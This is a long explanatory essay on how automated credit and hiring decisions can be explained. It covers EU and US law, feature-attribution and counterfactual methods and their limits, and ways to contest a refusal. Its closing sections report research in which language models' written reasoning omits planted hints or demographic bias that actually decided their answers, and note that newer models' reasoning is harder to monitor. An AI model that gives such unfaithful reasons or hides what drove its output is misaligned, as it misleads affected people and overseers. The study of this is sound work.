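Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its trade secrets excused it from saying more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that no country can decide the matter in advance with a general rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

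This procedure also makes it possible to check the company's explanation. The Viennese judges had worried that a company could send people false information if nobody could verify it. Under the ruling, the authority must balance interests but has no express duty to audit the explanation. Still, an official who has both the formula and the company's letter can compare them, even if the applicant sees only the letter.

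### "Criteria relied on" and the AI Act

To support its reading, the Court cited guidelines that a working party of EU data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. These advise organisations to find simple ways to tell people about the rationale behind a decision or the "criteria relied on" in reaching it, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. The phrase "criteria relied on" was already in the 2017 version, which IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* quotes.

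The criteria someone relied on in reaching a decision are most naturally understood as the ones that affected it. "Rationale" is vaguer, and a lender could read it as an invitation to defend its policy rather than state those criteria. The Court's phrase "actually applied" leaves much less room for this. South Korea's AI Basic Act calls for the main criteria behind a result, which raises the same question of whose criteria it means.

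The GDPR right does not cover a decision in which a person plays a meaningful part. A clerk who routinely accepts the system's recommendations does not meet that standard. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It applies even if a person makes the final choice, provided the organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from the Act's list, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

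Suppose a council officer refuses someone a benefit after reading an AI-generated risk score and the claimant's bank statements. To explain the system's role, the council has to establish how much the score influenced the officer. The officer may believe that the statements decided the case. If the council's records show that the officer refuses nearly everyone with a high score, whatever their statements contain, that belief is probably wrong. Article 86 therefore reintroduces a problem that full automation avoids, because people can be wrong about why they made a decision.

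Loan applicants may not be able to use Article 86, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone, the directive entitles that person to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. If Górski is right, Article 86 will matter more for decisions about jobs and benefits than about loans.

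It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amendment published that July postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and access to essential services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026.

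Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is among those postponed. An employer could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation before then. A rejected candidate could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article itself if they had wanted to delay the right. The employer's reading seems closer to the wording, which requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, but a court or clearer guidance is needed to settle the question.

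### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons. These must be specific, so lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must give the real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. Lenders must therefore disclose the operative criteria, but not the mechanism or a justification. Our applicant might receive a letter that lists only "income" and "missed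 payments", without mentioning that an income of 40,000 would have been enough.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued two circulars that applied these requirements to complex algorithms. Under the circulars, lenders could not use a model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons, or pick the closest reason from a sample form if it did not reflect the actual one. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but this did not change the regulation they interpreted, which makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

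### Whether people need an explanation or a justification

An applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them will probably want to know why it should count. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), argue that describing a model's rules helps people evaluate it only if the rules make intuitive sense. Machine learning is often useful because it finds patterns that are not intuitive. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how and why they built the model, so that others can judge those choices.

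Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), defends explanations because people need them to look after their own interests. Someone who knows the rules an institution applies can plan around them and protest if it misapplies them. The Court of Justice gives a similar reason for the GDPR right, which is that people can hardly contest an automated decision, or express their view of it, without understanding the reasons for it.

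Babic and colleagues think this emphasis on explanation is misplaced. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains why he donated, but it does not justify the donation, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

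Babic and colleagues argue that the usual tools for explaining opaque models are meant to provide motivating reasons but do not. Such a tool typically fits a simple formula around one decision after it is made, and the formula would be different for the next applicant. They argue that organisations should therefore offer normative reasons, which they can supply without opening the model. They conclude that a right to a justification, rather than to an explanation, is what matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan decisions.

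Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people trust although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Clinical trials and regulators give people reason to trust it without an account of the mechanism. In another example, an algorithm orders a queue for kidney transplants, placing fifty White patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of fifty healthy Black patients in their twenties. Explaining how the algorithm ranked Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, would not answer his obvious complaint. He needs a moral defence of the queue, and it is hard to think of one, although Babic and colleagues consider whether a genuinely random draw could supply it.

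Justifications also force decision-makers to commit to something others can challenge, and may prompt them to think again. Babic and colleagues do not want computers to write justifications, because they doubt a machine can derive the right values from facts. They also do not want one for every prediction. They see little point in justifying each step of high-frequency trading, but think decisions about medical care often call for justification.

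Górski also thinks technical explanations often fail consumers, who may learn only that an AI system was involved, or may be given formulas and weights with no clear connection to their own situation. Górski proposes reading the right to an explanation broadly, so that it covers both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

### What a justification can hide

There are good reasons to want both kinds of explanation. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can produce false justifications, but one of their examples shows how serious the problem is. They imagine an algorithm that allocates organs using legitimate, sensibly weighted factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use this to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. But people can object to the rule about cars only if they know about it.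 A hospital could defend its queue by citing medical need and the likelihood of success, which would be both good normative reasons and the official criteria, and the patient would never learn that a car had made the difference.

Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification may rest on outcomes as well as principles, so auditors would also check who receives the organs. This check would probably expose the postcode problem, because auditors know to compare ethnic groups, but they have much less reason to compare owners of red sports cars with everyone else.

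Auditors who find a disparity still have to explain it. In another of the paper's examples, doctors treat the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that the policy may remain justified if the White patients are sicker, but perhaps not if illness is harder to detect in the Black patients. The justification therefore depends on the operative criteria, and someone has to investigate whether the decisions respond to illness itself or only to the signs of illness that the measurements pick up.

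The comparison with appeal courts has a similar weakness. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. So reviewing only a judge's stated reasons is reasonable as long as nobody has evidence that something else decided the case. Such evidence is rare for judges, but a lender can look for it in its own model at any time by altering an application and rerunning the model.

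Their criticism of explanation tools may be right, but it does not apply to every kind of explanation. "The network would have accepted you without the missed payment" reports what happens when the lender runs the network on a different input. It attributes no motive to the network and does not depend on a simplified formula that might misdescribe it.

Statements like this can be valuable even when they offer no practical advice. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant would have received credit if they were 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, but could use this information to argue in court that the lender discriminates by age. A lender free to choose its own justification would be unlikely to disclose this information.

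The lender should therefore find out what its model relied on before it defends the refusal. Otherwise it may defend a rule that the model does not follow. With the loan formula, it can quickly confirm that the missed payment changed the decision, and then has to defend letting one missed payment cancel out 40,000 of income. With two hundred inputs, it cannot try every combination, so it needs a method for deciding which inputs to test and which to report.

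## Feature scores and what-if explanations of single decisions

Researchers have developed general-purpose methods for making this choice. Most of them run the model on altered versions of an application and condense the results into a summary short enough for a letter. It helps to try them on the loan formula before relying on them for a network, because we already know what the formula does. Our applicant, with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment, scored 5 and needed 10.

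### Fitting a line around one applicant

Even a complicated model may behave simply for applicants who closely resemble one another. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. The software invents many applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, usually using only a few features. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The lender's formula is already linear, so LIME returns its original parameters, 0.5 and −20.

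For a network, the answer depends on how much the invented applicants differ from the real one. Suppose a network's score doesn't change with income below 38,000 but rises steeply above that. If the invented incomes all lie within 2,000 of the applicant's, LIME will give income a coefficient near zero. If they range 15,000 either way, the coefficient will be large. Each line describes the network reasonably well over its own range, and the lender has to pick the range. The software also draws the invented applicants at random, so two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned against overlooking such uncertainty.

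A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score at the applicant's exact position instead of over a range. For the loan formula, this again gives 0.5 and −20. Gradients take little compute for neural networks but are useless for decision trees, because a tree's output is flat between its cut-offs. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, even if income decided the case.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline case to the real one. In image recognition, the baseline might be a black picture. If our lender uses the earlier comparison case as the baseline, someone with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments, the method gives the correct split of 5 points for income and 20 for the missed payment.

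### Dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score for a set of comparison cases, called the reference data.

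Suppose the people in the reference data have an average income of 25,000 and an average of 0.5 missed payments. Their average score is 12.5 − 10 + 10 = 12.5. If we give all of them our applicant's income, the average rises to 15, so income contributes +2.5. If we then give all of them one missed payment, the average falls to 5, so missed payments contribute −10. Everyone now has our applicant's values, so 5 is also our applicant's score.

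Changing the missed payments first would have made no difference for the loan formula, because the two features never interact. The order does matter for the lender that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment. If an applicant has both and nobody in the reference data has either, whichever feature we add first turns acceptance into refusal, and adding the other changes nothing. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so it assigns half of the refusal to each feature. The lender would still refuse an applicant who cleared only the bankruptcy, though the applicant might conclude from the scores that this would solve half the problem.

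The general formula for the contribution of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. In the most common version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference data. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature j joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half. With two hundred features, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ sets for each contribution, so software has to estimate the result or exploit the model's structure.

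SHAP contributions always add up to the right total, but a false split can too, so Lundberg and Lee add two more conditions. A feature that counts as missing must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its contribution must not fall. They prove that only one way of dividing the total satisfies all three conditions. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, this holds only for a given value function v, and the proof doesn't settle which v to use.

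### Changing the reference data

The lender could instead choose reference data with an average income of 40,000, still with 0.5 missed payments.

| | Average income 25,000 | Average income 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the reference data | 12.5 | 20 |
| Contribution of income | +2.5 | −5 |
| Contribution of missed payments | −10 | −10 |
| Applicant's score | 5 | 5 |

The lender would tell our applicant that their income counted slightly in their favour if it used the first set, and against them if it used the second. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns. Both explanations are faithful if the lender says which comparison it used, as with the two ways of finding the "main reason" under US credit rules.

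The shift can be greater in models where features interact. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) built a small example with two population groups. Comparing a person with their own group gave nearly all the credit to one feature, while comparing the same person with everyone gave nearly all the credit to another. They see no clear criterion for choosing the right comparison set in a real lending problem.

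A SHAP explanation therefore depends on a description of data, even if the trained model can score applicants without any. But the data described doesn't have to be the training data. A lender whose network learned from ten million loans could compare each applicant with the 500 people it accepted last month and say so in one line of the letter. For the loan formula, the calculation uses only two averages from the reference data. If features interact, the software needs the individual records, but the applicant can understand the comparison without reading them.

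### Rules and small changes

An anchor is a rule that picks out people who nearly all get the same decision as the applicant. Its precision is the share of those people who get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all people who satisfy the rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed finding the shortest rule with high precision. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the search, describes the goal as finding the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. Software estimates the precision by running the model on a sample.

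"At least one missed payment and an income below 40,000" is a perfect anchor for our applicant, since the formula refuses everyone who fits it. But suppose that 96% of people with a missed payment earn too little to make up for it. The rule "at least one missed payment" then has a precision of 96%. If the lender requires only 95%, the search will choose this rule because it covers more people, and the explanation will omit income altogether. Anchors, too, depend on data about other people, since in a richer city the same rule might have a precision of 70% and fall below the lender's threshold.

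A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that these explanations could help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result next time. We already have two simple ones for our applicant: an income of 40,000, or no missed payment.

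Software usually searches for the smallest change, but the lender has to choose the scale that determines whether 10,000 of income is a smaller change than one missed payment. The smallest change may also be impossible to make, or impossible to make without changing something else. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that what-if explanations often ignore how features affect one another. Someone who changes jobs to earn 40,000 will have spent less time with their current employer, so a network that uses both features might refuse them again.

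### Choosing among true statements

The lender can now tell our applicant that income helped, that income hurt, or that a higher income would have been enough, and all three statements can be true. Bordt and colleagues showed in 2022 how much freedom this gives a company. They applied four methods to one person's prediction and got markedly different charts of which features mattered. On a standard credit dataset with twenty features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

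Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues also found that two models which agreed on 94% of cases could have different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. Such differences can be legitimate, because models can reach the same decision for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The disagreement matters to a refused applicant because the lender chooses which explanation to send. A lender that expects a complaint has little reason to send the explanation most likely to support it.

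A lender can also manipulate a SHAP explanation. To calculate SHAP contributions, software combines one person's values with another's, which may produce an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of repayments. Because no such person will ever apply, the lender can change how the model treats these cases without altering any real decision. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated explanations in this way. A lender could apply a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to impossible applicants, so that the explanation partly describes the harmless rule.

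### What a feature score says about earning more

More recent results apply even when the lender is honest. An applicant who sees a contribution for income will probably want to know whether earning more would help, and the number can mislead them. In the loan formula, a higher income would have secured the loan. An applicant would hardly guess this from income's contribution, which is +2.5 when the reference data average 25,000 and exactly zero when they average 30,000.

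*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every method that is both complete and linear has this problem, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's contributions always add up to the right total. With a linear method, if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model.

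Suppose someone has to decide, from the contributions alone, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct. Each is the worst case over all the models that behave in that way. The theorem states:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

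Tossing a coin gives one half for each, a total of 1, so using the contributions is not guaranteed to give better results than ignoring them.

The proof uses models that give a feature the same contribution but behave differently near the applicant. For example, two models might use only income, with reference data in which everyone earns 25,000. Both models give a score of 2.5 at 25,000 and 5 at 30,000, our applicant's income, so income contributes +2.5 in both. The first model's score rises steadily with income, while the second's rises to 9 at 28,000 and is falling at 30,000. A small raise would therefore increase the applicant's score under the first model but lower it under the second.

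The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend like this, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply if the applicant knows that the model is linear and that the reference data average 25,000. They can then divide 2.5 points by the difference of 5,000 to find that each thousand is worth half a point.

To test whether the worst case is relevant to the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked twenty cases, and moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range to see how the model responded. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than chance. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

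Researchers have drawn these unsupported conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study in which researchers took contributions near zero to mean that certain clinical trial entry criteria had no effect on the tr

s' results. Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. If the question is whether an income of 40,000 would have been enough, one run with that income is more reliable than any contribution.

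*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks designed to explain themselves, objects that Bilodeau and colleagues give no clear way forward. It finds that separate feature scores fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Group scores would suit the applicant with a bankruptcy and a court judgment, because changing the decision would require removing both.

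### Explanations that rule nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026, revised 30 November 2026) examines whether a reader can learn anything about the model from an explanation beyond what the decision itself reveals. If our applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, they can start with a list of all possible trees. After learning their score, they cross out every tree that would have given a different one. After reading the explanation, they also cross out every tree that would have led to a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step can rule out some way of treating other applicants.

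More exactly, let F_predict be the models left after the first round and F_explain those left after the second. Draw a random sample S of other people. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size, there is a chance greater than zero that F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs on S than F_predict can:

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

An explanation that only repeats the score crosses out nothing in the second round, so it is uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that the usual methods do no better when the list of possible models is rich enough. They also prove that each method becomes informative under certain restrictions:

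| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slopes | the slopes are limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when precision is below 100% | the tree's depth has a limit, or precision is 100% |
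| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a limit, or no smaller change would reverse the decision |

The reason is similar in each case. A deep enough tree can give a tiny region a different output from everything around it. It could approve our applicant at an income of 40,000 and refuse them at 39,990 and 40,010. The counterfactual would be correct, but a random sample of other people would almost certainly contain nobody in that region, so the model could make any decisions about the people in the sample. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a deep enough tree can fit any finite number of them in the same way.

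An explanation can be faithful but uninformative. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, SHAP gives exactly how far each curve's value for the applicant is above or below that curve's average. But SHAP is uninformative for such models if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because an applicant who knows that an income of 30,000 contributed +2.5 still can't infer anything about what an income of 30,010 would contribute.

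This standard is in some ways too demanding for a refusal letter. The definition gives no weight to any single point, but an applicant may care a great deal about the one point named in the letter. Günther and colleagues reply that people use a counterfactual as a guide to similar situations, which is fair, since nobody reaches exactly 40,000 with every other detail unchanged. Their negative results also assume that features vary continuously, so that two people almost never share a value, but many of a lender's features are discrete. Thousands of applicants have exactly one missed payment, and if the lender also sorts incomes into a few bands, the possible models resemble functions that are constant on a fixed grid, for which Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative.

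Their test also requires the applicant to rule models out with certainty. Real training procedures may rarely produce a model that approves people only in a tiny region around 40,000. If so, the letter would make some models much less likely without excluding them. Günther and colleagues leave this weaker evidence to future work. They accept that the methods are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

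### What the lender could add

One response is to use simpler models. If the applicant knows that the decision tree uses at most three questions, an explanation rules out many possibilities. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to give companies any discretion over explanations would have to forbid opaque models. But a limit on complexity helps little unless it is tight. A tree that uses up to twenty questions can sort people into more than a million groups, and a counterfactual shows only that at least one of these groups gets a different output. That meets the definition of informative but tells the applicant very little. The definition only classifies explanations as informative or not, and Günther and colleagues name measuring the amount of information as the next step.

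A lender that keeps its network could also guarantee how stable the network is. Suppose our applicant scores 14 at an income of 42,000, four points above the threshold, and the lender guarantees that a change of 1,000 in income never moves the score by more than one point. The applicant then knows that any income from 38,000 to 46,000 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged. If the lender also guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, every income above 42,000 would have been enough too. The lender must build such guarantees into the model or prove them, because testing a handful of incomes cannot establish them.

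The same difficulty affects perfect anchors and smallest changes. If 1,000 sampled applicants fit a rule and the model refuses all of them, the lender can be fairly confident that exceptions are rarer than about three in a thousand. But it cannot be sure that there are none, which matters for arbitrarily deep trees, where only a perfect anchor is informative. Counterfactual search software tends to find a small change without proving that it is the smallest.

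### Challenging a refusal

So far, our applicant has wanted to know what to change, but an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs grounds for overturning it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals rarely supply them. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and the applicant may be right that the model is making an error. But it shows at most that the model is wrong about some cases similar to the applicant's, which is true of nearly every model.

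Counterfactuals have the same weakness. Suppose the lender refuses someone who earns 39,999 but would have accepted them at 40,000. If people this similar deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the lender can reply that accepting the person earning 40,000 would have been the mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better evidence for challenging a decision, including disagreement about the applicant among equally good models. The simplest evidence is an error in the input. If our applicant can prove that they never missed a payment, and the formula gives 25 once the error is corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. An applicant can also offer facts that the model never considered, such as proof that the payment failed because of a computer fault at the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never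 makes an ideal predictor less accurate on average. But real lenders usually have no model that can weigh the new facts, so the two sides have to negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside, but a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of it. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji. It would have selected him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer may report only the year of experience because it is the smaller change, but the counterfactual about race gives Kenji grounds to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote ask whether information is enough to trigger a review, which is a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues' question of whether it is enough to reverse the decision. This explains much of the difference between the two papers.

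They are still pessimistic about counterfactuals that companies select. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of ten protected characteristics would take 1,023 runs. And if a bank has recorded someone's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual will expose the error only if it mentions debts. It would be easier to show people their records and ask them to check.

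### A right to run the test

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to decisions involving algorithms, from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 (93%) where they obtained evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 (9%) where they did not. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with evidence succeeded 94% of the time whether they had a detailed explanation or none, and the four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

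These figures can't show that access to evidence causes challengers to win, and Stewart calls them "diagnostic rather than causal". Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and a strong case may lead a judge both to order disclosure and to rule for the challenger. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and two of the paper's tables give different counts, 11 and 13, for the completed cases that lacked evidence. The coding rules may also account for part of the result. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challenger could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are likely to have better cases anyway. The finding about explanations is suggestive but based on very few people who had only an explanation.

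Stewart proposes letting affected people test the system themselves. In an invented example, Maria, who is 58, gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring system that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. Each person would get 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision, without seeing how it works inside.

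Huang and Grote recommend something similar, as do Freiesleben and colleagues, independently. Huang and Grote would limit the number of tests, since unlimited access could let people copy the model or infer private information, and would provide case workers to help people decide what to try. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to such tests, although the EU's Court of Justice has left open whether what-if information is enough in CK's case.

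Bordt and colleagues had gone further in 2022, arguing that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations. This is sound advice for a regulator with plenty of time and staff, but an applicant with 50 tests can't change each of 200 inputs even once. The applicant could use SHAP or LIME to choose which ones to try first, and a poor choice would waste a test but wouldn't put a false statement in the letter. The lender can likewise use feature scores to find promising changes and report only those it has confirmed by running the model.

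Tests reveal little if the company can recognise them. A lender could supply a test version that treats everyone fairly and use a different one for real applications, as carmakers programmed engines to emit less during emissions tests. Stewart would therefore require companies to log any difference between the two versions, and would have regulators run their own unannounced tests.

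## The reasons a language model gives and the computation behind its answer

A lender that uses a language model can ask it why it recommended a refusal, which seems easier than running the application repeatedly. The answer arrives in seconds, in good English, and will probably mention the income and the missed payment.

The model produces this stated reasoning in the same way as the decision. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, using its parameters and all the text so far. If the lender asks for reasons after the refusal, that text contains the instructions, the application and the word "refuse", and the model adds something likely to follow. A person who knew nothing about the model could write a convincing explanation from the same material. Unlike that person, the model can still draw on the internal activity that led to the refusal, but ordinary training does not ensure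 that it does.

Reasoning models write out steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then uses this text to reach its decision, so the steps can help cause it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of such models, describes how earlier researchers tested for this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. Suppose a lender's model writes "The applicant has missed one payment" and then recommends refusal. The lender can change "one payment" to "no payments" in the reasoning and let the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, it didn't need that sentence. The missed payment may still have mattered, because the model can also read about it in the application.

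### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning more easily when they already know what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

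In a loan application, the hint could be a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model refuses only when the note is there, but cites the applicant's income as the reason, a letter based on its reasoning will omit the note that decided the case.

The results depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The results also depend on how mentions of the hint are scored. Researchers usually use another program to judge whether a vague phrase counts, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that the measured rate is sensitive to the choice of program. A hint can also appear in the working text but not in the final answer, so a loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss it.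 *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in models whose parameters are public.

Some evidence is more favourable. An earlier comparison, which *Lie to Me* also describes, used only one kind of hint but found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, mention their biases significantly more often than models trained without it.

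*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, since a faithful explanation may leave things out. A model could work through a question properly and let the hint decide between two close answers, in which case its written steps would be true but incomplete. But a refused applicant mostly wants to know what decided the outcome, so an explanation that leaves this out is of little use to them, even if every sentence in it is true.

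Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary test questions. One warning sign is a model that answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and gives different reasoning for each. A lender could test for this by asking "Should we approve this application?" and, separately, "Should we refuse it?" If the model says yes and gives good reasons both times, those reasons can't have determined its answers. Reasoning models did better than others in this study but were still not entirely faithful.

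Written reasoning may be less informative in newer models. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain much of the work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even earlier models could probably decide a loan application with a few simple facts without writing out the steps.

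### Bias that the reasoning did not mention

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar gap in decisions about people, without planting a hint. They asked language models whether to interview job candidates and varied the race and gender that a résumé suggested. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in a simple test setting, but stopped working when the researchers added realistic context, such as details of the hiring company. Making the models reason step by step removed the bias only temporarily.

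In one scenario, a model's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined the model's written reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and found that it did not reveal the bias.

Changing one detail and comparing the decisions, as the lender did with its network, exposed the bias. If the model rejected one of these résumés, a faithful explanation would have been, "You would have got an interview if your résumé had suggested a different race or gender." Nobody could have written that explanation from the reasons the model gave. An employer would have to repeat the runs before sending it to a candidate, because a single changed decision could be due to chance. The gap in interview rates is much firmer evidence, but it describes the whole group, not any one candidate.

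Karvonen and Marks got more reliable results by intervening inside the model than by rewording its instructions. An employer who knows to look for a bias could therefore reduce it even if it never appears in the model's stated reasons.

### Reporting weights that nobody stated

Models can sometimes describe their own criteria well. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) generated random weights for the attributes in many kinds of decision, then trained language models on examples of choices that followed those weights. For our lender, the weights might be 70 for income, 15 for years in the current job and −40 for missed payments. Each training example would show which of two applicants ranks higher under these weights, without stating the weights themselves.

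Plunkett and colleagues first used the models' choices after training to measure how far the models had absorbed the weights. They then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute, and the models could report this well. Because the weights were random, the models could not have got them right by repeating what people usually care about, as a model could if asked whether lenders dislike missed payments.

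The researchers then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. This training also improved the models' reports of weights that the experiment had not instilled and that they already used for other decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a related technique, introspection adapters, which trains a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples.

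This is a counterexample to one version of the argument that nobody can explain a decision without the training data. A person can ask the model for its weights and get a roughly correct answer without seeing any training examples. The lender can also check the answer without them, by inventing pairs of applicants, having the model choose one applicant from each pair, calculating the weights that best fit its choices and comparing these with the weights it reported.

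However, the experiment was favourable to the models in some ways. Its rules used a short list of attributes with fixed weights, and a real assessment may not work that way. If a model counts a missed payment heavily for the self-employed but hardly at all for teachers, no single weight for missed payments is correct. A list of weights can also mislead about a single decision, because it describes the model as a whole.

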